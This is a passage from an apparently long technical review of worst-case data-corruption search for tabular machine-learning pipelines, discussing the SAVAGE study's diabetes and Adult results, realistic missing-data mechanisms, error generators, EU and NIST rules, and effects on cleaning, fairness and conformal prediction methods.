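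Splitting the test set makes results on small tables less precise. Halving the 272 diabetes test rows raises the standard error of F1 to about 0.04, more than half of the gap at the 10% budget. Cross-validation uses the data better. It divides all 905 people into five parts and runs the whole procedure five times, with a different part as the reporting set each time. Everyone then counts once towards the reported result, and the standard error falls to about 0.015. This requires five searches instead of one.

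The search can also use a new split for every try, so that it doesn't keep favoring a pattern because of the peculiarities of one set of patients. Lévesque, whose work Schneider and colleagues also review, tuned one type of classifier on 118 datasets and found that this reshuffling improved results on new data, while setting aside an extra set just for choosing the final setting made them worse. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), a study of tuning that includes data preparation, also mentions different splits as a remedy but notes that the field has no agreed solution. Reshuffling reduces overfitting during the search but doesn't replace the reporting set, because the search still selects the lowest score.

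The SAVAGE paper comes closest to a held-out test when it checks that patterns from a sample of the mortgage data also harm the full table, but even that sample was about 35 times the size of the diabetes data.

Trying the frozen pattern on other models shows whether the damage is specific to the model used in the search. If a pattern found with a random forest also badly harms a logistic regression and a neural network, it probably distorts the data in a way that would mislead almost any model. If it harms only the random forest, the result may still be real, but it describes a weakness of that model. Failure to carry over is therefore poor evidence that the result is a fluke, which should be tested on the reporting set instead.

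### When the search stops too early

A search can also err in the other direction, by missing the worst pattern. The true expected score of the pattern it found is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case score. The raw search score may lie on either side of the true minimum, because selecting the lowest of many noisy scores biases it downward, while an incomplete search biases it upward. Scoring the selected pattern on a separate reporting set removes the downward bias but not the upward one.

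The second error does not undermine the claim that a benchmark overlooks serious harm, since a better search could only strengthen that claim. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to declare a pipeline safe or compare methods. On Adult, for example, the search did far less harm with the KNN imputer than with the mean imputer. This may be because the KNN imputer is more robust, or because its weak points are harder to find.

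Nobody can prove in this way that a search was complete, but several checks can expose one that wasn't:

- **Restarts.** Searches that start from different seeds should end at similar scores. The standard deviation of 0.14 for the mean imputer suggests that at least one of the five searches missed a much worse pattern, unless the seeds also changed the data split.
- **Larger budgets.** A cap of 50% allows everything that a cap of 30% allows, so the lowest score should never rise with the budget. With a neural network on Adult, Zhu and colleagues report 0.34 at both. Either the harm had reached its limit by 30%, or the search at 50% had room that it failed to use.
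- **Borrowed patterns.** If a pattern found for another pipeline does more harm than the pipeline's own worst pattern, the direct search fell short. Adding the hand-designed patterns to the list of candidates catches the embarrassing case in which people had already written down something worse.
- **Planted traps.** The experimenter can build a table whose worst pattern is known. The invented table of 1,000 people would be a hard one, because a search that sees only accuracy gets no hint that the collapse is close. A score based on the predicted probabilities would give it one.

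### Choices made by the researchers

Held-out data corrects for luck in choosing a pattern, but not for the choice of dataset, scenario and score. People make those choices before the search starts or, more worryingly, after they have seen some results.

In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) measured how much such choices can matter. They reanalysed a finished benchmark of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 cancer datasets in 288 ways, all of them defensible. These combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways of handling failed runs and four ways of combining the results. Eight methods came first in at least one analysis, and another four ranked second at best. The thirteenth, which ignores all patient features, ranked third at best. For 11 of the 13 methods,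 a researcher who changed one choice at a time to favour that method would have needed at most two changes. The choice of performance measure and datasets affected the results most.

Nießl and colleagues point out that many of the differences between these methods were small, which makes rankings unstable. Averaging the results differently would not remove a gap of 0.51 in F1. But Nießl and colleagues also warn that studies introducing a new method tend to favour it, and the SAVAGE paper is such a study. The scenarios, datasets, imputation techniques and models in Shades-of-Null combine into up to 6,300 settings that Zhu and colleagues could have re-tested, but they published results for only one, at two budgets. They had an innocent reason for choosing the scenario, but the dataset is the smallest in the benchmark, so noise could inflate the search's result most there.

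To estimate how much hand-designed patterns usually miss, a team needs a sample of settings that nobody chose for their results. With a fast imputer, the team could draw 20 of the 6,300 settings at random, announce them in advance and publish every outcome.

Benchmark authors, by contrast, make choices that bias scores upward. For their main results on imputation, Arif Khan and colleagues show the model with the highest F1 on each dataset. If six models were equally good and their scores on the diabetes test set were independent, the highest would average about 0.03 above the true value. Comparing such a score with the lowest score from a search overstates the gap, because the first is biased upward and the second downward.

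Nießl and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is finished, reporting the alternatives and publishing the code. Blinding would be especially useful for the control missing from the diabetes study, hand-written rules that use the diagnosis. The people who write these rules should not have seen what the search found, because anyone who has read the SAVAGE paper knows which rule to write.

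### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison between hand-designed and searched patterns if its authors state:

- how many rows and how many cells each pattern actually damaged, and what gaps the test data had;
- the imputer, the model and how they tuned it;
- the score of every hand-designed pattern, including the worst;
- the number of pipeline runs for the search and for the random baseline;
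- which rows steered the search and which produced the final score, with the number of positive cases in each;
- the complete searched rule, including the damaged column, with the mean and spread over fresh draws;
- how they chose the dataset, scenario and score, and which others they tried.

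## Judging whether a searched pattern could occur in practice

The main objection to worst-case testing is that a searched pattern may never occur in a clinic, even if it does as much harm on new patients as it did during the search. A program that can blank any value for any group of people will eventually find a combination that ruins the model's predictions. An F1 of 0.36 on the diabetes data would then reflect the freedom of the search more than how well the model is likely to perform in use.

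Zhu and colleagues use "adversarial" to mean the most harmful pattern "within the bounds of what the user considers realistic", which need not be rare or extreme. Users can set those bounds before the search, for instance with historical error rates, regulatory rules or the validation checks they already run. They can also judge the result afterwards, because SAVAGE returns a short, readable rule. If the rule looks unrealistic, they can exclude it and search again.

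This reply is reasonable for someone who knows how the data was produced, but a rule can be easy to read and still implausible, such as one that blanks the income of people born on a Tuesday. Zhu and colleagues also don't describe anyone with that knowledge reviewing the diabetes rule. They call missing values that depend on the label "a realistic setting that needs to be tested", but don't name anything that would cause the pattern in the diabetes rule.

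If a user excludes only the rule for diabetics with at most two pregnancies, the next search may well return the same rule with a limit of three. The user has to exclude whatever seems unrealistic about the rule, such as any use of the number of pregnancies. A team that wants its model to pass could also keep rejecting patterns until only mild ones remain. It is safer to fix the constraints before the first search and to publish the rejected patterns with their scores and the reasons for rejecting them.

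### Gaps in census tables

Zhu and colleagues' evidence that real missing values have structure comes from 398 public census tables, which contain over 1,100 columns with missing values. For each of these columns, they trained a model to predict from the other columns which values were missing. The F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns.

If the values had gone missing completely at random, the other columns would have been no help. The result is therefore good evidence against benchmarks that only blank random rows. It is a little weaker than it looks, because F1 is easy to push up in a column that is mostly empty. If a share $q$ of the values is missing, a model that answers "missing" every time scores

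$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q},$$

which exceeds 0.9 once $q$ is above 0.82. Zhu and colleagues don't report how full the columns were. A comparison with shuffled gaps would settle how much of the 91% comes from nearly empty columns.

Many of these gaps may exist because census forms skip questions that don't apply, not because of errors. For example, occupation is blank for a child and rent is blank for a homeowner. Age perfectly predicts the blank occupations of children, but there is no true answer for an imputer to recover.

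The census result also has no bearing on the label, because a census table has no label until someone picks a column to predict. Suppose a researcher uses one of these tables to predict adults' incomes. The blanks under occupation were perfectly predictable, and they all disappear when the researcher removes the children. With $R$ for the gaps, $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the label, the census test supports

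$$P(R \mid X) \neq P(R),$$

while the diabetes rule needs

$$P(R \mid X, Y) \neq P(R \mid X).$$

Testing the second statement would mean choosing a label for each table and checking whether adding it improves the prediction of the gaps. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test, so evidence that the gaps depend on the label has to come from elsewhere.

### Gaps that depend on the outcome

Lending is the clearest case. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and credit statisticians call the attempt to fill in these outcomes reject inference. Zhu and colleagues write that loan datasets lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. They cite three works for this, but two are about cancer registries and only the third, a 2021 article on reject inference, is about lending, so the claim is less well supported than it appears.

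Rejected loan applicants have no repayment record, but this gap may or may not depend on whether they would have repaid. If the lender uses a formula based only on the recorded features, two applicants with identical files have the same chance of rejection, whether or not they would have repaid. The outcomes are then missing at random (MAR). If a loan officer also reacts to something outside the file, such as a rumour about the applicant's employer, the gaps can depend on the outcome even among applicants with identical files, which makes the outcomes missing not at random (MNAR). Zhu and colleagues do not make this distinction in their loan example, where they treat "rejected" as a value of the repayment outcome.

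Credit data is also an imperfect precedent for the diabetes rule because its missing values are labels rather than features. Medicine offers a closer precedent. Zhu and colleagues mention health records in which a "low-risk" flag leads to fewer laboratory tests and also correlates with insurance status and demographics. Doctors order tests for people they suspect are ill, so whether a result exists depends on largely the same factors as the diagnosis.

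In this case, though, the missing values mostly belong to healthy people, whereas the diabetes rule removes values from diabetics. Losing values from healthy people can be just as harmful. In the invented table of 1,000 people, let $X = 1$ stand for a high test result. Suppose doctors skip the test for 300 of the 400 healthy people whose result would have been normal. Most of the remaining results are high, so an imputer that fills in the most common value enters "high" for all 300. The people recorded as high now include 400 who are ill and 400 who are healthy, and the model does no better than chance. This can happen simply because doctors are good at guessing who is healthy.

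The harm usually appears only if the gaps in use differ from those in training. Ferrini and colleagues argue that such a difference can be expected because data collection may be fully automated at the time of use, so that every value is present or the gaps no longer depend on what the values are. A model trained on paper questionnaires and then connected to a hospital's computer system would face such a change.

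#### How statisticians describe such gaps

Statisticians treat the gaps as part of the data. In a selection model, which Cherifi, Sportisse and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Logistic Regression with Missing Covariates*, use for MNAR features, the joint probability of the outcome $y$, the features $x$ and the pattern of visible entries $r$ splits into three factors:

$$p(y, x, r) = p(y \mid x)\; p(x)\; p(r \mid x, y)$$

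The first two factors describe the patients, and the last describes how their values go missing. A SAVAGE rule is an abrupt version of the last factor, with a fixed probability of a blank inside one group and zero outside it. Statisticians more often use a smooth curve with a coefficient for the outcome, which is zero if the outcome has no effect on whether a value is missing. They estimate the coefficient that best explains the gaps in the data, while SAVAGE searches for the most harmful one. The two approaches could be combined by limiting the search to coefficients that are plausible given past data. But any estimate of the coefficient depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because nobody observes the missing values.

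*Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes two cases of missing labels. In the missing at random (MAR) case, borderline examples are less likely to have a label because annotators find them hard. In the missing not at random (MNAR) case, each class has its own probability curve for a missing label, as when one kind of patient is harder to follow up. If the analyst models the curves correctly, the missing labels can even improve the estimate of the boundary between the two classes.

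Even a less extreme dependence can matter. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) examines methods that combine a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for the unlabelled cases. In one simulation, houses above the 60th or 80th percentile of price were two, five or ten times as likely as cheaper houses to have a recorded price. None of the estimators remained valid, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier. If the labelled sample is small, the mildest setting raises the share of expensive houses in it from 40% to about 57%, and the harshest from 20% to about 71%. These rules are much less extreme than one that blanks only diabetics' answers, although they biased an estimated average rather than making a classifier collapse.

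### Tying a search to real errors

The simplest way to judge a searched pattern is to compare it with the rates at which errors have occurred before. In *Extending GouDa*, Restat, Conrad and colleagues (2026) describe a generator of artificial tables. To check that its error types occur in practice, they examined systems at a production site of a global pharmaceutical company. One system had 6.9% missing values and 5.7% redundant entries. Another had 0.1% missing values and 11.5% erroneous values. In a third, neither of the two error types they counted exceeded 0.2%.

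Budgets of 30% or 50% look excessive next to these figures, but the units may differ. If 2.55% of the cells in a table with 20 columns are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 40% of the rows contain at least one error ($1 - 0.9745^{20}$). An overall rate also doesn't show how concentrated the errors are. A missing rate of 6.9% could mean that everyone occasionally skips a question or that one department never fills it in. GouDa can reproduce the rate but places its errors at random, and MAR and MNAR errors are only planned for a future version. A low budget also doesn't guarantee safety, as the search on the Adult data showed at 10%.

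#### Catalogues and validation checks

Another problem is that the search considers only the types of damage someone has given it. A catalogue of errors helps with this. Bhadauria and colleagues list 35 error types and error indicators, sorted into missing, incorrect and redundant data. They drew on five earlier taxonomies and added types that those had neglected, such as disguised missing values, where "Unknown" or −99 stands in for a blank. Each entry has a formal definition, so a team can turn it into a corruption template for the search or a validation check for the real data.

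The checks matter because a pattern that the software would reject is no threat. A simple range check catches the salary of −65,000 in the catalogue's example database, but it doesn't catch a missing telephone number, and no check of the stored values can reveal an employee who was never entered in the table. Bhadauria and colleagues have to define a missing row by reference to all the real people the table should cover, so finding one in practice requires comparing the table with an outside list, such as the payroll. Selection bias is therefore the type of damage that ordinary validation is least likely to remove from the search. The catalogue doesn't establish how often each error occurs or whom it affects.

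#### Generators trained on real errors

A generator can partly learn from examples which errors are realistic. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on annotated errors from 12 datasets, including hospital records, flights and a household income survey. The model, TableEG, takes part of a clean table and returns a cell to change, the type of error and the wrong value. An older rule-based generator, BART, might turn the film title "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX". TableEG might replace it with "The Truman Show", or change a running time of 142 minutes to 521.

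Across four test datasets, TableEG's errors averaged 78% on a score of similarity to real errors, compared with 49% for BART and 50% for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. The score relies on TableEG's own internal representations, so it may favour TableEG. TableEG also matched the real distribution of errors across columns more closely than BART did. On flight data the overlap was 82%, against 35% for BART. On a table of beers it was only 40%, against 16% for BART.

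The beer table shows how hard it is to be sure that errors are real. Liu and colleagues write that they prioritized datasets with naturally occurring errors. Restat and colleagues, who rebuilt the same table with GouDa, write that its creators cleaned it by hand and then inserted the errors. If that is right, some of the supposedly real errors that TableEG learned from were artificial.

Liu and colleagues also ran existing error detectors on real and generated errors, and the results were mostly similar. For Raha, the best of the detectors, the F1 scores were:

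| Dataset | Generated errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Movies | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Companies | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Marketing survey | 0.59 | 0.36 |

In three of the four cases, the generated errors were easier for Raha to detect than the real ones, by a wide margin for the survey. A test with generated errors could therefore still overstate how well a cleaning tool works.

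TableEG has a more basic limit for judging a searched pattern. It picks each error from a randomly drawn part of the table, and the evaluation compares values, error types and columns, but not whose records contain the errors, which is what the diabetes rule describes. TableEG could make the wrong values in a search more believable, but it can't confirm that diabetics without a family history lose their values.

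#### Benchmarks with real gaps

Using naturally occurring gaps avoids the question of realism, but the true values are unknown. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues, 2025) compared 73 imputation methods on artificial gaps and also included datasets with real ones. Iterative methods, especially those in the R package mice, performed clearly best overall.

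Grzesiak and colleagues score imputations without the true values, using a method that is reliable only under a form of MAR, so their benchmark is least informative about the gaps that a search identifies as most harmful. It also can't measure the drop from a clean score, because no clean version of the table exists. Real gaps can still provide observed patterns to compare with a searched rule.

### Checking a single pattern

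The diabetes rule, which targets diabetics with no family history of the disease and at most two pregnancies, is a good test case. We assume the damaged column is family history.

1. **Name a cause.** Suppose the data comes from two places. A screening programme makes everyone tick "yes" or "no". A diabetes clinic's form has an open field for affected relatives, and patients with none leave it blank. After someone merges the two tables, the blanks belong to diabetics without a family history. This explains most of the rule but not the limit on pregnancies, so the next step is to drop that condition and test the shorter rule. If the model recovers, the harm depended on a detail nobody can explain.

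2. **Estimate the rate.** About 184 of the 633 training rows belong to diabetics. If the clinic supplied 40% of the diabetics and half of those have no family history, the merge blanks about 37 rows, or 6% of the table. This cause can't produce 30% damage, or even 10%. The search should run again with a budget of 6%, and that score is the one to take seriously.

3. **Ask whether existing checks would catch it.** An alarm that goes off when 10% of a column is missing would stay silent. One that compares the missing rate between patients with and without the diagnosis would go off at once, because one rate is 20% and the other zero. Few teams are likely to have the second alarm, but it takes only a few lines of code.

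4. **Look for it in past data.** Under the rule, every blank belongs to a diabetic, compared with about 29% of all participants. If 10 earlier blanks all belonged to diabetics, chance would be a very poor explanation ($0.29^{10}$ is about 4 in a million). If only three of them did, the rule in its strict form can't have produced them.

For less obvious patterns, the fourth step needs a statistical test. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) trains three versions of a model to predict where a column's errors are. The first uses the whole table, the second uses the whole table with the error positions shuffled, and the third uses the table without that column. If the first version predicts better than the second, the errors depend on the data. If it also predicts better than the third, they depend on the column's own values. The test identified the right mechanism about 89% of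 the time on 101 complete datasets with injected gaps.

The test requires the true values behind the gaps, which a clinic rarely has. When Jung and colleagues supplied only the damaged tables, the marker for a missing value revealed every position, and the test almost never recognised gaps that were completely random. The test is also least accurate on the errors most relevant to the search, those that depend on the damaged value itself. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) applied it to typing errors, wrong units and similar faults. Accuracy was 71% to 73% for errors that depended on the damaged value, compared with at least 93% for errors that were random or depended on another column.

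Jung and colleagues left the label column out of their experiments, but the same idea extends to it easily. An analyst can train one model to predict the gaps from the other features and a second from the same features plus the label. If the second does better on held-out rows, the gaps carry information about the outcome. This version doesn't need the hidden values, because the training data contains every label. A positive result has two possible explanations. Diabetics may skip the question because they have diabetes, or people with affected relatives may skip it and also be diabetic more often. To tell which is true, someone has to telephone a sample of the people who left it blank.

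The first step is the easiest to abuse because people can invent a cause for almost any rule. One safeguard is to give domain experts a mixed list of hand-designed, searched and random patterns, without their scores or origins, and ask how plausible each one is in practice. If the experts rate the searched patterns no higher than the random ones, explanations invented afterwards for the searched patterns deserve little weight.

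### Weighing harm against likelihood

A plausible pattern may still be too rare to matter. Take the clinic's choice between two imputation methods again, and suppose that it retrains its model every month. With ordinary gaps, method A leads to 5 missed diabetics out of 100, and method B to 8. Under the searched pattern, A leads to 60 and B to 15. If the pattern affects a given month's data with probability $p$, the expected numbers are

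$$A: 5(1-p) + 60p = 5 + 55p, \qquad B: 8(1-p) + 15p = 8 + 7p.$$

| Probability of the pattern | Missed with A | Missed with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| 6.25% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 16.0 | 9.4 |

B does better in the worst case, and A does better on ordinary data. Which has the lower expected harm depends on whether $p$ is above or below 6.25%. The clinic doesn't need to know $p$ exactly, but even judging which side of 6.25% it falls on can take a lot of data. After 24 months without the pattern, $p$ could still be as high as 12% at the usual 95% confidence level, and it would take 47 months without it to bring that upper limit below 6.25%.

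A good validation check changes the calculation more quickly. If it catches the pattern nine times out of ten before training, method A remains the better choice until $p$ reaches 62.5%. The clinic might also prefer B at a lower probability if it can't accept a month with 60 missed patients. It would then be accepting three extra misses in ordinary months to guard against such a month.

This calculation should cover all the similar rules a fault could produce, rather than one exact rule. The chance that a real fault affects precisely the diabetics with no family history and at most two pregnancies is close to zero, but the same faulty form could produce dozens of similar rules that do similar harm. Their combined contribution is $\sum_c P(c)\,L(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the probability of pattern $c$ and $L(c)$ is the loss under it. It is therefore more useful to judge whether the cause is plausible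 than whether the exact rule is.

### What the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework ask for

Zhu and colleagues present worst-case search partly as an answer to regulators, who they say want systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable" failures. In the EU's AI Act, that phrase belongs to the risk management rules in Article 9, not to Article 15. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. It also requires resilience to errors and faults that may occur in the system or its surroundings. That wording excludes damage that can't happen, so a plausibility check is a sensible way to decide which searched patterns are relevant. Article 10 addresses gaps in training data more directly, requiring the data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

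NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It lists validity, reliability and the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. Zhu and colleagues cite the companion profile on generative AI as their source for the framework, although their experiments use models that make predictions from tabular data.

Neither text requires a worst-case search or sets a minimum score for a model on corrupted data. Zhu and colleagues go further, concluding that certifying robustness requires a system like SAVAGE. A company could use a search to show that it had looked for foreseeable faults if it also recorded why it kept or rejected each pattern. An F1 of 0.36 under a corruption rule with no known cause wouldn't by itself put the company in breach of either text.

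## What changes for data cleaning, fairness and uncertainty methods

The diabetes comparison is a small part of the SAVAGE paper. In most of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues ran the search against data-cleaning tools, methods that make predictions fairer, and methods that attach a margin of error to each prediction. They compared the results with those on clean data, not with those on a hand-designed benchmark. The experiments therefore show how far a corruption pattern found by the search can lower a method's score, but not how much of that loss a benchmark like Shades-of-Null would have missed.

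### Data cleaning

The tests cover the same four imputers (mean, median, KNN and iterative) and the same four automated tools as the comparison with random search. Of the tools, H2O adapts the least and does little beyond filling in the mean. BoostClean chooses from a list of ways to detect and repair errors, Diffprep tunes the preparation steps together with the model, and AutoSklearn searches over preparation steps and models.

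With a logistic regression, blanking less than 10% of one column lowered the AUC by more than 0.05 for most of these methods. Blanking 30% lowered it by more than 0.15 for most. The exceptions were Diffprep and the KNN imputer on a dataset of credit card defaults, and the methods in general on SQF, a dataset of police stops. Zhu and colleagues explain that SQF has fewer highly predictive columns, so the search has less predictive information to remove.

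These losses are slightly overstated for some methods, because Zhu and colleagues measure every loss from the highest AUC that any method reached on clean data. A method that scored 0.02 below the best one on clean data therefore starts with a "loss" of 0.02.

Methods that estimate each missing value individually, or adapt the cleaning to the model, generally held up better than filling in the mean. Filling in the median did worse than filling in the mean in every experiment, which is surprising because outliers affect the median less. The cause is yes/no columns, where blanking a few well-chosen values can flip the median but shifts the mean only slightly. Suppose 55 of 100 people have a 1 in some column and 45 have a 0, and the pattern blanks 15 of the 1s. The visible values are now 40 ones and 45 zeros, so the median imputer wrongly fills in 0 for all 15 people, while the mean imputer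 fills in 0.47.

Label errors and selection bias did more harm than missing values at the same corruption budget. With 15% of either error, all four automated tools tested on Adult fell below an AUC of 0.6, a worse result than with 30% missing values. On the Employee data, 25% took all four below 0.45. This comparison leaves out imputers because they have nothing to fill in when a label is wrong or a row is gone. Zhu and colleagues list only BoostClean as targeting label errors, and only BoostClean and AutoSklearn as targeting selection bias, so some of these results show tools failing on errors they weren't designed to handle.

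In the invented table of 1,000 people, a wrong label does more damage than a blank. Of the 500 people with $X=1$, 400 have the disease and 100 don't. To stop the model from predicting disease for this group, a pattern has to blank $X$ for 300 of the 400. Relabelling just 150 of them as healthy has the same effect, because each wrong label takes one person from the ill side and adds one to the healthy side, leaving 250 on each. Dropping rows takes 300 deletions, the same number as blanking. But in a table with many columns, dropping a row removes all the evidence about that person, while a blank leaves the other columns intact.

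No tool was best throughout. With a 5% budget of label errors or selection bias, Diffprep had the highest AUC in three of four cases. AutoSklearn did well under selection bias and poorly otherwise. H2O never came first but was relatively stable. Zhu and colleagues attribute this stability to H2O's simplicity, since a tool that barely adapts to the data is less affected when the data is misleading.

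The choice of model mattered as well. Random forests, which varied least between cleaning methods on Adult, also kept an AUC on Employee more than 0.1 above those of single decision trees and neural networks. Trees and forests also ranked the cleaning methods in much the same order, probably because both split the data in the same way. Someone who tests cleaning methods with one model can't assume that the order holds for a very different one. (Diffprep's code supports only logistic regression, so it doesn't appear in these comparisons.)

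### Fairness

For fairness, Zhu and colleagues used a logistic regression on Adult and searched, with a 10% budget, for the corruption pattern that made the model most unfair. They measured unfairness by the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of actual positives that the model identifies. A gap of 0.22 could mean that the model identifies 60% of high-earning men and 38% of high-earning women.

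They tried four ways of reducing the gap:

- **Reweighing** gives each training record a weight, so that group and label look unrelated.
- **Learning Fair Representations (LFR)** recodes the records to hide which group a person belongs to.
- **Fair Sampler** selects the records to train on, and its design allows for wrong labels.
- **Fair Shift** adjusts the training data for a change in how strongly group and label are correlated.

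On clean data, the ordinary model had an F1 of 0.555, and the four methods all reached at least 0.471.

| Method | F1, label errors | Gap, label errors | F1, selection bias | Gap, selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LFR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler | 0.20 | 0.06 | not tested | not tested |
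| Fair Shift | not tested | not tested | 0.35 | 0.13 |

LFR has the smallest gap because its model identifies almost no high earners. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would be perfectly fair by this measure, but it would be useless. Fair Sampler and Fair Shift reduce the gap under the errors they were designed for, but they can't recover the accuracy lost to those errors. About a quarter of the people in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000, so predicting a high income for everyone would give an F1 of about 0.40, higher than that of any model in the table.

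Most of the loss in F1 comes from the data corruption rather than the debiasing. Label errors lowered the ordinary model's F1 by 0.235, and using Fair Sampler lowered it by a further 0.12. Under selection bias, using Fair Shift lowered F1 by only 0.03. Some of the loss may be easy to repair. If the pattern relabels high earners as low earners, a 10% budget covers about 40% of all high earners, and a model trained on those labels will predict "high" too rarely. Lowering the cut-off for that prediction could recover part of the lost F1. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would show how much, but Zhu and colleagues report only F1 here.

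Reweighing made the gap worse than doing nothing, under both types of error. Its formula suggests how this can happen. For group $s$ and label $y$, the weight is

$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)},$$

with all three probabilities taken from the recorded data. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 300 in each group are high earners. There is nothing to correct, so every weight is 1. Now relabel 200 of the high-earning women as low earners. The 100 women still recorded as high earners get a weight of 2, which brings the weighted rates back into line at 20% for both groups. But the 200 mislabelled women remain in the training data as low earners, with a weight of 0.89 each. If they have something in common, such as a degree, the model still learns that women with degrees earn little. The recorded rates look equal while the errors are still there.

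Two omissions limit what we can conclude from these results. Zhu and colleagues don't report the equal-opportunity gap on clean data, so we can't tell how much of the 0.22 gap the errors caused. They also don't say whether they tested all the methods on the same error pattern or ran a separate search against each one.

### Uncertainty

Conformal prediction turns a single predicted number into an interval. The user sets a coverage rate, such as 95%, and the method guarantees that intervals contain the true value at least that often:

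$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Split conformal prediction, the standard version, trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another, the calibration set. With 100 calibration patients and a target of 80%, the method sorts their 100 errors, takes the 81st smallest, and adds and subtracts it from every new prediction. The guarantee holds even for a terrible model, though its intervals will be wide. It does require the calibration patients and the new patients to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and went through the same process.

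CP-MDA-Nested is a variant for incomplete data. It hides extra values so that it can compare calibration records and new records with the same gaps.

Zhu and colleagues tested both on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, using a model that predicts how severe the disease will become. They allowed SAVAGE to blank one column in up to 30% of the training rows, but the patterns it found blanked only 20% to 24% of rows on average.

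| Target coverage | Method | Clean data | Searched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Split conformal | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| 95% | CP-MDA-Nested | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| 80% | Split conformal | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| 80% | CP-MDA-Nested | 81.6% | 73.5% |

When coverage falls from 95% to 89%, about one interval in nine misses the true value, instead of the one in 20 a user would expect.

CP-MDA-Nested assumes that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the outcome once the features are known, or $P(R \mid X, Y) = P(R \mid X)$. SAVAGE's pruning rules require every missing-value pattern to use the label, so the search violates this assumption by design. Split conformal prediction fails because the training data has missing values that the test data lacks, so the two are no longer exchangeable.

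A hypothetical example shows how intervals become too narrow. Suppose a model's predictions are off by at most 40 points for 70 of the 100 calibration patients and are 60 points too low for the other 30, who have severe disease. The 81st smallest error is 60, and intervals of ±60 cover everyone. Now suppose a corruption pattern removes one measurement from the records of exactly those 30 patients. The model learns to associate the filled-in value with severe disease, and its errors for them shrink to 20. The 81st smallest error is now at most 40. New patients with severe disease have complete records, so the model still underestimates them by 60, and their intervals miss the true values. Coverage is 70% instead of the intended 80%.

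In this example, coverage can fall systematically only because the damage reaches the calibration set. If the search had damaged only the rows that train the model, the guarantee would still hold. Zhu and colleagues don't specify which rows their patterns affected.

Chance could also account for much of the measured fall in coverage. If a fifth of the 442 patients were used for testing, the standard error of a 95% coverage rate is 2.3 percentage points. Picking the lowest of 100 equally harmless patterns would then lower coverage by about 3 points if the scores had a correlation of 0.75, and by about 6 if they were independent. The two falls reported at the 95% target are 4.5 and 6 points. At the 80% target, the same selection would lower coverage by 5 to 11 points, and the reported falls are 9.2 and 8.1. The guarantee certainly no longer applies to such data, but these numbers are weak evidence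 of how far coverage drops in practice.

### Lower scores, broken guarantees and changed rankings

A corruption pattern found by automated search can show practitioners that a method's score may fall much lower than expected, that a promised property no longer holds, or that a different method would have been the better choice.

Zhu and colleagues clearly show the lower scores. The drops in AUC on Adult are far too large to be due to chance on a dataset of 45,000 rows, and they occur with every cleaning method. It follows from theory that the guarantees break, but the measured size of the effect is in doubt. Changed rankings would matter most to someone choosing a tool, but the experiments don't establish them, because each cleaning method may have faced a different corruption pattern.

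Invented AUC scores for two methods show how misleading that can be.

| | Pattern found against A | Pattern found against B |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A scores higher than B under both patterns, but B looks more robust, with 0.50 against 0.40, if each method is judged only by the pattern found by the search against it. This happens because the search against B missed the more damaging pattern already found for A. Running every method on every pattern and comparing each method's lowest score corrects the error.

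Diffprep looked good at small budgets. Its lead on the credit card data could mean that it is robust, or that the missing-value patterns used to test it missed its weak points, since their columns were borrowed from the iterative imputer.

Better evidence that rankings depend on the type of damage comes from hand-set patterns. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* proposes a method that learns to fill gaps and classify at the same time, and compares it with five standard imputers on 36 datasets. When 30% of values were missing in training and 50% in testing, the new method beat the best standard imputer in 82% of cases. With 10% missing in training and 30% in testing, it did so in only 25%. It also tended to win when the test gaps were MNAR and lose when they were MAR. Among the standard methods, median imputation recovered slightly more of the accuracy on complete data than MissForest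 (70% against 69%), although MissForest was one of the leaders in Shades-of-Null. A modest grid of missingness rates and mechanisms was enough to find these reversals without a search.

### Robustness claims for tabular foundation models

The strongest models for tables have changed since the SAVAGE experiments. A tabular foundation model learns in advance from a huge number of mostly synthetic tables. To make predictions for a new dataset, it reads the labelled rows as context, much as a chatbot reads a prompt, and predicts the remaining rows without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on seven benchmarks. One of them, BeyondArena, includes tests on hospitals or countries absent from the training data, and on records from a later period. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models in such tests. These tests provide useful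 evidence about natural differences between datasets, but they don't include deliberately corrupted data.

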